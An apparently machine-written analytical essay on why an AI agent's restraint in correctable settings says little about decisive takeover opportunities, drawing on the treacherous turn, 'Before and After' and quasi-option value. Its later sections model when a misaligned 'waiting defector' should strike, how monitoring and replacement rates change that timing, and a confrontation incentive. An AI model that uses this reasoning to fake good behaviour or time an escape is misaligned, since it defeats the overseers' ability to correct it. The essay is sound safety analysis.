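# Irreversibility, option value and what an AI agent's restraint can show about decisive opportunities

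## What makes an AI agent's opportunity decisive

An AI agent is a software system, today usually a large language model with tools, that acts on its own to carry out tasks, for example by running code, sending messages, moving files or spending money. Nearly every permission that lets an agent do useful work also lets it do damage, so before developers and customers grant an agent more permissions, they look at what it did with the ones it already had. Employers extend trust to new staff in roughly the same way, and this approach works for most purposes. Several writers on AI safety think it fails in one case, when an agent gets an opportunity whose misuse nobody could repair afterwards.

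In the first of two imaginary cases, a company gives a coding agent write access to its customer database and keeps nightly backups on a system the agent cannot reach. One night the agent deletes the database against its instructions. Customers complain, an engineer reads the logs, someone revokes the agent's credentials, and by the next afternoon the company has restored all but a few hours of records. The agent's developer now has a transcript of what went wrong and can retrain the model on it.

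In the other case, an agent can permanently remove everyone's power to stop it. Suppose it could copy itself to computers that no company or government controls, and disable every means of shutting them down. If it tries this and succeeds, many people may understand exactly what went wrong, but none of them will be able to stop it.

### The terms

The *overseer* is the people or institutions that grant an agent its permissions and can, for now, correct it. For the database agent, that means the company and, behind it, the developer. *Defection* is an agent knowingly acting against its overseer's instructions or interests to serve some other aim. This excludes mistakes, such as a coding agent deleting a live database that it took for a test copy. *Restraint* is an agent not defecting when it has an opportunity to, whatever its motive. A loyal agent shows restraint, and so does one that is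 waiting for a better opportunity.

An opportunity to defect is a *correctable opportunity* if the overseer could still notice the defection, stop the agent, repair the harm and change the agent afterwards. It is a *decisive opportunity* if a successful defection would end the overseer's ability to correct the agent.

The size of the harm does not determine whether a case is decisive or correctable. If the company had kept no backups, its loss would have been permanent and might have ruined it, but people could still have shut the agent down and the developer could still have changed it. Strictly, that case fits neither definition, because the harm can't be undone but the agent can still be corrected. It is grouped here with the correctable cases because someone can still learn from it.

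The word "successfully" also matters, because a failed attempt leaves the overseer in place with very good evidence about the agent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) that people might catch AIs attempting to take over and learn from that.

An opportunity can also be decisive against one overseer but not another. An agent that locks a company out of its own servers has escaped that company's control, but the hosting provider can still cut the power. Most of the literature concerns the case where nobody is left who can stop the agent. An AI, or a set of AIs, has a *decisive strategic advantage* if it could disempower humanity if it tried.

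Carlsmith distinguishes four ways AI agents could disempower humans. In the unilateral form, one agent could take over without help. In the coordination form, several agents could take over together and are able to coordinate. In the other two, many agents seek power without a common plan, and their separate attempts disempower humans over either a short period or a long one. He imagines an agent that escapes from a laboratory and copies itself across server farms in one country, and a second that later does the same in another country, perhaps without knowing of the first. People may have regained full control before the second escape if it comes six months after the first, but they may not have if it comes only a few days after. An act that people could correct on its own can therefore contribute to a loss of control that they can't correct.

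Not every form will necessarily arise. Carlsmith thinks people should aim for a world in which no single AI holds the unilateral kind, by keeping everyone else strong enough to resist it. He expects the coordination kind to be harder to avoid, because the defences against any one powerful agent will probably consist largely of other powerful agents. He also observes that the ability to take over is a probability of success, so there may be no particular day on which an AI acquires it. A later section takes up the dispute over whether decisive opportunities then differ from correctable ones in kind or only in degree.

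### The argument in four premises

With these terms the argument is short.

1. If an agent takes a decisive opportunity and succeeds, the overseer can no longer correct it.
2. So nobody gets to observe that failure and do better next time.
3. A capable agent can tell decisive opportunities from correctable ones, and may act differently when it has a decisive one.
4. So an agent's restraint in correctable settings is weak evidence about what it would do with a decisive opportunity.

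Premises 1 and 2 concern the overseer's position, and premise 3 concerns the agent's conduct. Premise 4 is an inference and, strictly speaking, the conclusion. Each needs its own support, but discussions of the subject often treat support for one as support for another. Someone can fully accept premises 1 and 2, for example, and still expect the agent to behave well.

Premise 1 is true by the definition of "decisive", but whether any agent will ever have such an opportunity is an open question. Premise 2 adds that the overseer loses the chance to learn, a loss that economists can put a value on, as the next section explains. Together, the premises make being wrong about an agent more serious without making it more likely. In Carlsmith's example, someone who sips from a new bottle of water could not learn from the mistake if the bottle held a deadly poison, yet people accept the risk because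 poison is so unlikely. The same goes for a small experiment beside a supervolcano, if all the evidence indicates that it could not set off an eruption.

Premise 2 is also narrow, because it covers only the decisive failure itself. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing in July 2026. That failure was not decisive, because people were still around to notice and analyze it.

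The probability of trouble has to come from premise 3, which requires that the agent be able to recognise a decisive opportunity and have some reason to treat it differently. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical writing on AI safety, suggests two such reasons. Past a certain level of capability, an agent can take by force what it previously did better to get through cooperation and trade. It can also resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals, so it has less reason to keep its operators happy.

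The half about recognition gets less attention, and it can fail. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, describes a laboratory that can effectively oversee only some of a batch of otherwise indistinguishable tasks. The unwatched tasks might offer a dangerous option that the watched ones do not. But if the agent cannot tell them apart, it cannot save its defections for the unwatched ones, and its record on the watched tasks is representative of its conduct on the rest. Premise 3 therefore depends partly on what the overseer lets the agent learn.

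Premise 4 depends almost entirely on premise 3. Premises 1 and 2 explain only why nobody can make up for the shortage of evidence by testing the decisive case. The word "weak" also needs an argument, because machine learning ordinarily relies on this sort of extrapolation. A developer trains a system in one set of situations, checks that it behaves well in a second, and infers that it will behave well in a third that cannot be tested. As Carlsmith notes, this inference is weaker if the AI knows which situations the developer can safely test and is behaving well there in order to reach the third. How much weaker depends on how likely such an agent was in the first place.

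### From the treacherous turn to Before and After

The best-known early version is a story in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which AI spreads through cars, factories and armies. The smarter systems have fewer accidents, so the public concludes that smarter means safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. It cooperates and shows good judgment, so they release it. Bostrom calls what follows the treacherous turn, in which an AI that cooperated while it was weak strikes without warning once it is strong enough.

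Bostrom warned against reading the treacherous turn only as a story about an AI that plots from the start, which is how readers usually remember it. He describes an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy, and which for a long time does so by giving helpful answers and earning money. Once it is intelligent enough, it sees that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. It had behaved well until then because it had not yet found this option, not because it was pretending. In another variant, an AI malfunctions on purpose, in some interesting or reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failure will put more trust in the next system, which has similar goals. This is a problem for anyone who relies on learning from correctable failures, because an agent could stage a failure to control what they learn from it.

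Bostrom emphasizes the agent, and so mostly premise 3. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shifted the emphasis to the engineers. In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) wrote that they must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time an AI is intelligent enough that a misaligned system (one whose aims conflict with its makers') would kill everyone. He accepts that weaker systems will provide a lot of information beforehand, but he thinks most of the danger comes from having no second attempt. He believes people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work if they could rewind time after each disaster and try again without limit.

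The same list includes a version of premise 3 in machine-learning terms. Yudkowsky argues that training has to happen where mistakes do not kill anyone, so any good behaviour it produces must survive a large "distributional shift", a change between the situations a system learned from and those it meets later. In his account, an agent first considers defeating its creators "for real" when it fully expects to succeed and sees little to gain by waiting another month. Earlier, safer settings can only approximate that choice. He adds that the operators' habits, formed by running systems that were not fully dangerous, may fail at the same moment.

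Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares combine these ideas in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, defines "Before" as the period when an AI is too weak to kill its makers or resist their attempts to align it, and "After" as the period when it could do so if it preferred to. The alignment has to hold After, even though all safe testing happens Before.

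Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that you are thinking of making a co-worker called Bob dictator of your country. You might first make him mock dictator of your town and see whether he abuses the position. They call this a poor test. A real dictator can order the army to intimidate parliament and take charge of the next election, while a mock dictator can only misuse pretend powers in front of townspeople who can beat him up and deny him the job. The trial could still rule Bob out if he abused even mock power, but good behavior would show only that he can behave while others have the power to punish him.

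Bob is the same man in the town hall and in the palace, but Yudkowsky and Soares also worry that an AI's mind may change a great deal as it grows more capable, and that it may build successors whose internals differ from anything researchers have studied. They compare this to Newtonian mechanics, which passed an enormous number of tests, yet anyone who had used it to send cargo between stars at close to the speed of light would have failed. The advance warnings were slight, among them a small discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. If the analogy holds, evidence from Before can mislead even when no agent intends it to, and premise 4 could be true of agents that have never deceived anyone.

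Carlsmith would prefer that an AI not gain new capabilities and dangerous options at the same time. It is much harder to predict what a kind and honest person will do with a chance to kill you and take your money if you first give them a drug that enhances intelligence. He recommends that developers raise an AI's capabilities only while it has no dangerous options, and test it thoroughly again before it gets any. That would bring the real case closer to Bob's, though Bob's case is still hard.

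### A problem that may be soluble

Carlsmith's 2025 essay also contains the most useful statement of the problem by someone who thinks people might solve it. He calls the problem "generalization without room for mistakes". An "input" is everything about the situation an AI is in, and a dangerous input gives the AI a real option of going rogue with catastrophic results. "Generalization" means getting safe behaviour on dangerous inputs by training and testing on safe ones. "Without room for mistakes" means that if developers fail on a dangerous input, they cannot adjust their methods and try again. Succeeding once is not enough, because later systems will bring new dangerous inputs, but an early success would be meaningful evidence for the method behind it.

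He thinks this might not be so difficult taken alone. He too has a Bob, a best friend, and is quite confident that this Bob would not kill him given the chance, although Bob may never have had the chance. Engineers landed people on the Moon on the first attempt. An AI needs to be safe only on the dangerous inputs it will actually encounter, not on every one that someone could devise.

The two Bob examples support opposite conclusions because they involve different kinds of evidence. The town trial is a single short test of a man who wants the job and knows who is watching. Confidence in a close friend is based on years of acquaintance in situations nobody designed as tests, and on a general understanding of how people work. For premise 4, it therefore matters whether an overseer's evidence about an AI agent is more like the trial or the friendship.

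Carlsmith breaks a solution into four steps:

- get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, with evaluations accurate enough to know that it does;
- make sure that it is not faking this good behaviour;
- rule out any other reason why the behaviour would break down on dangerous inputs;
- give it instructions that forbid going rogue.

He expects the last to be easiest and the second hardest, because an agent that fakes well looks just like a safe one. He thinks it "highly plausible" that people will fail.

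His disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is narrow. They accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, citing the designers of space probes, but say that this takes a solid understanding of the system, which nobody has for AI. Carlsmith agrees that the understanding is missing but hopes that researchers can build it in time, with a great deal of help from AI systems. Neither side disputes premise 1 or premise 2. They disagree about whether people can learn enough about the high-stakes case from similar cases where less is at stake, a question Carlsmith had already separated from the rest in 2024.

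## Quasi-option value: the cost of giving up the chance to learn

In the 1970s, economists studying wild land worked out how to quantify the loss in premise 2, the lost chance to learn and do better. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a society should develop a natural area if it cannot undo the development and does not yet know what the area is worth. They found that the prospect of learning strengthens the case for waiting, even for someone who is not particularly averse to risk. Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year, and Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, later showed how the idea relates to the ordinary value of information.

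### Whether to develop wild land

Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, explain why wild land suits this kind of analysis. Most endangered species are undiscovered and live in tropical forests. A species' uses are hard to predict before anyone has studied it, and extinction is irreversible. One of their examples is a wild relative of corn that grew in a remote part of Mexico planned for development. Unlike farmed corn, it is a perennial, so farmers would not have to replant it every year. Fisher and Krutilla thought a successful hybrid could save American farmers about four billion dollars a year, though they called the figure highly conjectural.

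Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a simple version of the model, in which a planner decides how much of a tract of land to develop now and how much to develop later. The planner knows the current benefits of development but not the future ones, and cannot reverse any development. Benefits are proportional to the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop all of the land or none of it. The model also assumes that what the planner learns does not depend on whether any land is developed. For example, biologists can study the plants while the land stays wild.

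Two planners have the same beliefs, but one expects to find out by the second period what the land is worth and the other expects to find out nothing. If they both develop now, they get the same expected benefit, because neither has a choice left to make. If they both preserve the land for now, the planner who will learn does at least as well and usually better. That planner can develop if the plants turn out to be useless and preserve if they turn out to be valuable, while the other has to choose one use for both cases.

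This follows from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of the best outcomes is at least as high as the best of the average outcomes. The prospect of learning can therefore raise the value of waiting but never lower it, and it doesn't affect the value of developing now. So a planner who expects to learn will sometimes preserve land that the other planner would develop, but never the reverse.

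Fisher and Hanemann applied partly hypothetical numbers to the corn case. They assumed a 25 percent chance that preserving the land would produce any future benefit and a 90 percent chance that developing it would. The expected future benefits were 0.763 billion dollars for preservation and 3.111 billion for development. Keeping the choice open was still worth 0.328 billion dollars, because the plant might turn out to be very valuable. A planner should therefore develop now only if doing so is worth at least 0.328 billion dollars more than preservation in the current period. A planner who ignored the possibility of learning would develop for any current advantage.

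Irreversible steps can still be worth taking. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985), an earlier note defending the original result against a critic, quotes Arrow and Fisher as saying that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which one then weighs against the costs as usual.

### Three ways to value waiting

*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) separates two reasons for waiting and provides the most convenient formulas. A decision-maker can act in the first period ($x_1 = 1$) or wait ($x_1 = 0$). If they wait, they can act ($x_2 = 1$) or not ($x_2 = 0$) in the second period. Acting is irreversible, so $x_1 = 1$ forces $x_2 = 1$. The decision-maker gets $u_1(x_1)$ in the first period and $u_2(x_1, x_2, \theta)$ in the second, where $\theta$ stands for whatever is uncertain at the start. $E$ is the expected value, or probability-weighted average.

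Acting now is worth

$$V(1) = u_1(1) + E\,[u_2(1,1,\theta)].$$

The value of holding off depends on what the decision-maker will be able to do later. With learning, they find out $\theta$ and then choose:

$$V^{l}(0) = u_1(0) + E\,[\max_{x_2} u_2(0,x_2,\theta)].$$

If they can postpone the decision but will learn nothing, they have to choose on the basis of averages:

$$V^{p}(0) = u_1(0) + \max_{x_2} E\,[u_2(0,x_2,\theta)].$$

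And if the choice is now or never, holding off means giving up the project for good:

$$V^{n}(0) = u_1(0) + E\,[u_2(0,0,\theta)].$$

The formulas for learning and for postponing without learning differ only in the order of $E$ and $\max$. A decision-maker who will learn takes the best option in each possible case and then averages over the cases, while one who will not learn has to average before choosing.

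Three differences between these values matter for the decision. The *net present value* (NPV) is the value of acting now minus the value of never acting. *Quasi-option value* (QOV) is the value of being able to use later information if the decision-maker postpones the irreversible step. *Simple option value* (SOV) is the value of still being able to take the step later if the decision-maker expects no new information.

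$$NPV = V(1) - V^{n}(0)$$

$$QOV = V^{l}(0) - V^{p}(0)$$

$$SOV = V^{p}(0) - V^{n}(0)$$

Neither QOV nor SOV can be negative, because a decision-maker is free to ignore new information or an extra choice. Added together, they give the whole advantage of waiting with learning over never acting. This leads to Traeger's rule, which is to act now only if

$$NPV > QOV + SOV.$$

SOV is easy to overlook. Someone who turns down a good project today but can still do it next year loses only the part of its value that the delay takes away.

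In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and then pays either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Its NPV is 1. Let $\beta$ be the value today of one unit received next period, assumed to be less than 1 because people prefer benefits sooner. Then SOV is $\beta$ and QOV is $\beta/2$. Without learning, the decision-maker should act now, since $\beta$ is less than 1. With learning, waiting is better whenever $\beta$ is above two thirds, because the decision-maker can skip the project if it turns out to pay nothing.

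### An authority nobody can revoke

The same calculation applies to an overseer deciding whether to give an agent authority that nobody could take back, such as control over the systems people would need to shut it down. Suppose the authority produces a benefit of 1 in the first period, whether or not the agent is safe. In the second period it produces a benefit of 10 if the agent is safe and a loss of 80 if it is not. The overseer thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the agent is safe. Withholding the authority produces nothing, and there is no discounting. Suppose also that waiting one period reveals whether the agent is safe. The case for waiting depends on this assumption, which is generous.

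| The overseer's choice | First period | Second period (expected) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant now | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1 | 2 |
| Wait, then decide knowing the agent's type | 0 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Wait, then decide with no new information | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1 | 1 |
| Never grant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

NPV is 2, so an overseer who thinks of the decision as now or never will grant the authority. But QOV is 9 − 1 = 8, and SOV is 1 − 0 = 1. Waiting is therefore worth 8 + 1 = 9 and granting now is worth 2, so the overseer should wait.

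The QOV of 8 is the expected harm (a 0.1 probability of losing 80) that the overseer avoids by learning whether the agent is safe before deciding whether to grant the authority. An overseer who grants it now will also learn this in the second period, but too late to act on it.

If the overseer must decide now or never, granting makes sense only when the probability that the agent is safe is above about 88 percent. If the overseer can wait and waiting reveals the agent's type, granting now makes sense only when that probability is above 98.75 percent. At that threshold, the chance of an unsafe agent is 1 in 80, so the expected loss of 80 × 1/80 cancels the benefit of 1 from starting early.

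The 10 that a safe agent produces later does not affect this second threshold, because the overseer gets it by granting the authority either now or after waiting. If the future benefits were 10,000, a now-or-never calculation would strongly favour granting, but it would still be better to wait. Large future benefits are a reason to grant the authority at some point, but they are a reason to grant it immediately only if the delay would lose some of them.

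Waiting is still better even for an impatient decision-maker, who counts second-period benefits and harms at only a fraction $\beta$ of first-period ones, as long as $\beta$ is above one eighth. The result is much more sensitive to the probability and size of the harm, which an overseer would know least about in a real case.

### A different option value with a similar name

Economists who study business investment use another measure. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) treats an investment opportunity as a *real option*, which is the right, but not the obligation, to take a costly and irreversible step at a time the holder chooses. The overseer in the example holds a real option to grant the authority, and an agent that could defect at any time would hold one too.

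In Traeger's notation, the Dixit-Pindyck option value (DPOV) is

$$DPOV = \max\{V(1), V^{l}(0)\} - \max\{V(1), V^{n}(0)\}.$$

This is the best the decision-maker can do when they can wait and learn, minus the best they can do when they must choose now or never. For the overseer it is 9 − 2 = 7.

QOV (8) and DPOV (7) differ because they compare waiting with different alternatives. QOV is the gain from waiting with information rather than without it, given that the overseer will wait. DPOV is the gain from having the option to wait at all. Without that option, this overseer would have granted the authority and expected to gain 2, so DPOV counts only the improvement from 2 to 9. Equivalently, QOV plus SOV is 9, and subtracting the 2 that the overseer gives up by not granting now leaves 7.

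Suppose the overseer can buy a perfect test of the agent, with results due next period. If the overseer has already decided to wait, the test raises its expected payoff from 1 to 9 and is worth up to 8. If it was about to grant the authority, the test raises its expected payoff from 2 to 9 and is worth up to 7. Fisher and Hanemann call quasi-option value a "conditional" value of information because it assumes the decision to wait has already been made. In their model, it is at least as large as the value of the same information to someone who has not yet committed to waiting.

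Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two option values were equivalent. Fisher took the difference between the value of the opportunity with and without learning, and treated the remaining terms as cancelling. They cancel if waiting is the better choice in both cases. But in the authority example, an overseer who expects to learn nothing does better by granting now, so the difference is 9 − 2 rather than 9 − 1. Mensink and Requate pointed out in 2005 that the two values are equal only in special cases, and Fisher conceded.

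The difference can affect a decision. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) works through an example from Dixit and Pindyck's book, in which a firm can build a factory for 1,600 that makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 now, and next year the price will move permanently to either 100 or 300, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now has an NPV of 600. Committing now to build next year is worth 545, and waiting to see the price is worth 773, so DPOV is 173 and QOV is 227. A manager who compared the NPV of 600 with QOV alone would wrongly build immediately. Adding the SOV of 545 to QOV shows that waiting is better.

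Because of cases like this, the 2015 paper recommends using DPOV in applied work. Traeger agrees that it is probably the most straightforward decision rule, but thinks QOV and SOV together explain more about the trade-off. QOV is also closer to premise 2 of the argument about AI agents, since it isolates the part of the loss from being unable to learn and then act on what is learned.

The same paper also describes QOV in financial terms, as the smaller of the values of two options, a call (a right to buy) and a put (a right to sell). In the authority example, the call corresponds to the expected benefit of being able to grant the authority to a safe agent, which is 9, and the put to the expected harm avoided by withholding it from an unsafe one, which is 8. QOV is therefore 8. It is largest, at just under 9, when the agent has about an 89 percent chance of being safe, because the overseer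 is then most undecided about granting the authority next period without new information. If the overseer becomes 99 percent sure that the agent is safe, QOV falls to 0.8, because new information is worth less to someone who already has good reason to be confident.

### What the result requires

*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, lists three conditions: uncertainty, irreversibility, and a chance to learn by waiting. Removing any one of them from the authority example changes the answer.

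If the overseer already knew that the agent was safe, waiting would only lose the first-period benefit of 1. If the authority were revocable, the overseer could grant it now, collect the 1, find out what the agent is like, and withdraw the authority from an unsafe agent before it did any harm. That would be worth 1 + 9 = 10, which is better than waiting. So for the same agent, uncertainty and potential harm, an overseer should grant the authority if the opportunity is correctable in this way and wait if it is not. Granting revocable authority is worth 10 − 2 = 8 more than granting irrevocable authority, which is again the QOV.

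The third condition is the hardest to meet for AI. If the overseer learns nothing by waiting, QOV is zero and, under the rule, the overseer should grant the authority now, since 2 is more than 1. The overseer also has to get the information in time to act on it, and without taking the irreversible step. Fisher and Hanemann accept that if people can learn only by going ahead, as when a company drills a well to see whether there is oil, the value of learning can become a reason to act sooner.

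The calculation does not assume risk aversion. The overseer in the example would be equally happy with a certain 2 and a gamble worth 2 on average, and it still prefers to wait. An older concept, also called option value, does depend on attitudes to risk, and Fisher notes that it can be negative. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, tested whether the effect of learning was really due to risk aversion. They simulated a saver whose dislike of risk and willingness to shift spending between periods could vary separately. In some simulations, the prospect of learning led the saver to keep less money in reserve, the opposite of the usual result. They traced this to a strong preference for steady spending, not to a dislike of risk.

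Their paper also addresses a more serious limitation, which is that the original result covers only all-or-nothing choices or benefits that rise in proportion to the size of the step. Overseers can often grant authority in smaller amounts, and the benefits may not be proportional. Hanemann had already warned that some conclusions need changing when there are many possible levels of development, and several economists argued that the effect often fails in such cases. Narain and colleagues reply that some of the conditions their opponents called necessary are only sufficient, so the effect can still occur when those conditions aren't met. They regard the remaining exceptions as unusual. Two of the three helped develop the original theory, so they may be inclined to defend it, but anyone can check their mathematical counterexamples. An overseer choosing between granting irrevocable authority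 and withholding it faces something close to the all-or-nothing choice that the original result covers.

Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where delay avoids sinking money into controls that may prove unnecessary but allows more warming in the meantime. In the authority example, waiting gives up only the first-period benefit of 1. If delay risked a permanent loss, the calculation would have to include it.

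The theory shows that QOV exists under the right conditions, but not that it is usually large. There is little evidence of its size in practice, even for the environmental decisions that economists had in mind. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty about their value justified somewhat more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. In a survey about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, by contrast, the cost of committing now instead of learning for another year came to more than 75 percent of what people would pay for the improvement, though the survey had only 158 respondents.

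### Whether expected-value reasoning misses it

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, uses this literature to argue that AI systems are badly suited to irreversible decisions. Li claims that standard expected-value optimisation, on which most AI design relies, treats each decision as a one-shot calculation, so an optimiser will systematically underweight quasi-option value and commit too early.

This is true of only some expected-value calculations. Both calculations in the authority example multiply the same payoffs by the same probabilities. The now-or-never calculation gives 2 and favours granting, while the one that includes learning gives 9 for waiting and favours waiting. The now-or-never version goes wrong because it leaves out the overseer's later choice. Arrow and Fisher's result itself comes from maximising expected benefits over both periods, so it can hardly show that maximising them is a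 mistake. Li also cites Dixit and Pindyck's higher threshold for irreversible investments as a problem for systems that maximise expected utility, but a firm that maximises expected value and plans ahead will arrive at that threshold by itself.

Myrick Freeman, the environmental economist to whose criticism Fisher and Hanemann replied in 1985, makes the same point in a later book with colleagues, quoted in the OECD chapter. A decision-maker who already plans for later choices in the best way "has no reason to calculate quasi-option value". The plan already includes that value, so adding it separately would count it twice.

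Li is right that people often make the mistake. Fisher and Hanemann complained in 1985 that cost-benefit analysts tend to replace uncertain quantities with their averages, even when they could put off a decision until they knew more. Fisher later admitted that "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author" had done this. The 1985 note presents quasi-option value as a correction, a notional tax on the irreversible step. An overseer who ignores learning values granting now at 2 and waiting at 1. Subtracting a tax of 8 from the value of granting gives −6, so the overseer correctly waits.

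The economic theory cannot settle whether AI systems make this mistake, because that depends on how developers build and train them. Developers often train agents on the total reward from a long series of actions, and an agent trained this way could learn to keep its options open. The criticism applies more clearly to the common practice of reviewing each permission separately and granting it whenever the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm. An overseer who does this is making the now-or-never calculation, and will sometimes grant irrevocable authority that it should have withheld until it knew more.

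## Why an agent with bad aims might wait

An agent that means to defect has its own reason to value delay. If it tries and fails, the overseer will probably retrain or replace it, so it can probably try only once. Because it can choose when to try, it holds a real option. An agent that understands this may pass up a poor chance today for a better one later. Such an agent is a *waiting defector*, one that would defect but holds back until it is likely to succeed.

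### When to exercise an option

The standard rule for timing a step of this kind comes from *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986), and Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book gives the same rule. McDonald and Siegel's 1982 working paper of the same title illustrates the problem with a canal through Everglades National Park, a choice much like the one about wild land in the previous section. The government should build the canal only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin, and the rule gives the size of that margin.

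Suppose a firm can pay a fixed cost $I$, whenever it likes, for a project that is currently worth $V$. The value $V$ moves up and down unpredictably, and its volatility $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its percentage change over a year. The interest rate is $r$. The payout rate $\delta$ is the income the firm gives up each year by not yet owning the project, as a fraction of the project's value. The firm should invest when $V$ first reaches

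$$V^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\,I,$$

where $\beta$ is the positive solution of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\beta(\beta-1) + (r-\delta)\beta - r = 0.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how much the firm loses by waiting for a higher value. If the project is worth $V$ today, a promise of one dollar, paid when the project's value first reaches a higher target $C$, is worth $(V/C)^\beta$ dollars now. A firm that invests at $C$ makes a profit of $C - I$ on that day, so its plan is worth $(C-I)(V/C)^\beta$ today. A higher target brings a larger profit, but the firm will wait longer for it and may never get it. The best target satisfies $C = \beta(C-I)$, which rearranges to the rule above.

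With a volatility of 0.2 and interest and payout rates both at 0.04, the middle term of the equation disappears and the rest reduces to $\beta(\beta-1) = 2$. So $\beta$ is 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. The next table shows what different targets are worth to this firm if the project's current value and cost are both 1.

| Target value for investing | Profit on that day | Value of the plan today |
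|---|---|---|
| 1 (invest now) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.19 |

A firm that invests as soon as a project's value covers its cost gains nothing, even though the opportunity to invest was worth a quarter of that cost.

The opportunity may also vanish while the firm waits. McDonald and Siegel give the example of an inventor who delays launching a product, which becomes worthless when a rival brings out a better one. They show that this risk has the same effect as a higher interest rate. If the firm above faces an 8 percent chance each year of losing the opportunity, $\beta$ rises to 3 and the firm should invest when the project is worth 1.5 times its cost. With a 20 percent chance, it should invest at 1.33 times the cost. Waiting can make sense even when the prospects are poor. In some of their calculations, the project's value is likely to fall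 by a quarter over the next year, yet the firm should still wait until the project is worth up to 20 percent more than its cost.

An agent whose overseer may soon replace it is in much the same position as the inventor, but the comparison is inexact in two ways. A firm that invests is sure to get the project, while an agent that defects may fail. A project's value can also grow without limit, while the agent's chance of success can't go above 1. A simpler model fits the agent better.

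### A two-step model of defection

Suppose an agent can try to take control either now or in the next period. Success is worth 1 to it. Failure, replacement and permanent compliance are all worth 0. Its chance of success is $p_1$ now and $p_2$ later, and $s$ is the probability that it keeps both its aims and its position until then. Trying now is worth $p_1$ and waiting is worth $s \cdot p_2$, so the agent waits when

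$$s \cdot p_2 > p_1.$$

If its chance of success is 0.1 now and 0.9 later, the agent waits whenever $s$ is above about 0.11. Even an agent that sees only a one in five chance of lasting until the next period does better to wait, since waiting is worth 0.18 and trying now is worth 0.1. If the chance of success rises only from 0.8 to 0.9, the threshold for $s$ is much higher, at about 0.89.

A longer delay makes waiting less attractive. Suppose the chance of success stays at 0.1 for several periods before it jumps to 0.9, and the agent has an even chance of surviving each period. If the jump is three periods away, the agent has a 12.5 percent chance of surviving until then, which is just enough to make waiting worthwhile. If the jump is four periods away, that chance falls to about 6 percent, and the agent should try now.

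This agent gains from waiting because its odds improve, not because it learns anything, since it already knows both probabilities. Fisher, by contrast, wrote that the option to postpone an investment has value only because the investor learns something by waiting. In the terms of the previous section, the value of waiting here is entirely simple option value, with no quasi-option value.

Two agents with the same aims can therefore behave in opposite ways. An agent that expects to last will comply for now, and its record will look like a loyal agent's. If the other puts its chance of lasting at 5 percent, it will try to act on its aims immediately, and nine times out of ten the overseer will see it fail. The next section covers how much an overseer can infer from restraint when the agent could be either loyal or waiting.

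The overseer's policies affect whether a bad agent waits or acts early. A developer that often retrains or replaces its models lowers $s$, which gives the agent a reason to act before it is ready. A developer that leaves one model in charge of the same systems for years raises $s$. This doesn't mean a developer should try to provoke early attempts, since one in ten would succeed in this example.

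Good monitoring catches early attempts, but it also gives a patient agent a reason not to make them. In the model, the overseer notices every failed attempt. If half of all failures went unnoticed instead, and the agent could try again later after an unnoticed failure, it would wait only if $s$ were above 0.20. If the overseer never noticed any failure, the agent would have no reason to wait, because a failed early attempt wouldn't stop it from trying again.

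The model also treats compliance as worthless to the agent, which is a strong assumption. An agent may value its ordinary work or dislike harming people. If permanent compliance were worth 0.95 to it, it would never give that up for a 0.9 chance of an outcome worth 1. Raising the value of compliance can therefore remove the motive to defect, while making failure worse for the agent may only delay the attempt.

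### A model in which waiting never pays

The preprint *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about timing. It considers an agent that earns a reward $r$ at every time step for doing its work. At each step, its overseers shut it down permanently with probability $q$ ($p$ in the preprint). The agent values a reward one step away at a fraction $\gamma$, the discount factor, of the same reward now. At any step it can confront its overseers, with a one-off loss of $C$ in reward. The attempt always succeeds, and afterwards nobody can shut the agent down.

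If the agent always complies, it can expect

$$V_{\text{comply}} = \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-q)}.$$

If it confronts its overseers immediately, it gets

$$V_{\text{confront}} = -C + \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma}.$$

Saklakov calls the difference between them, $V_{\text{confront}} - V_{\text{comply}}$, the agent's confrontation incentive. When the reward per step is 1, this incentive is positive if the cost is below

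$$C^* = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-q)}.$$

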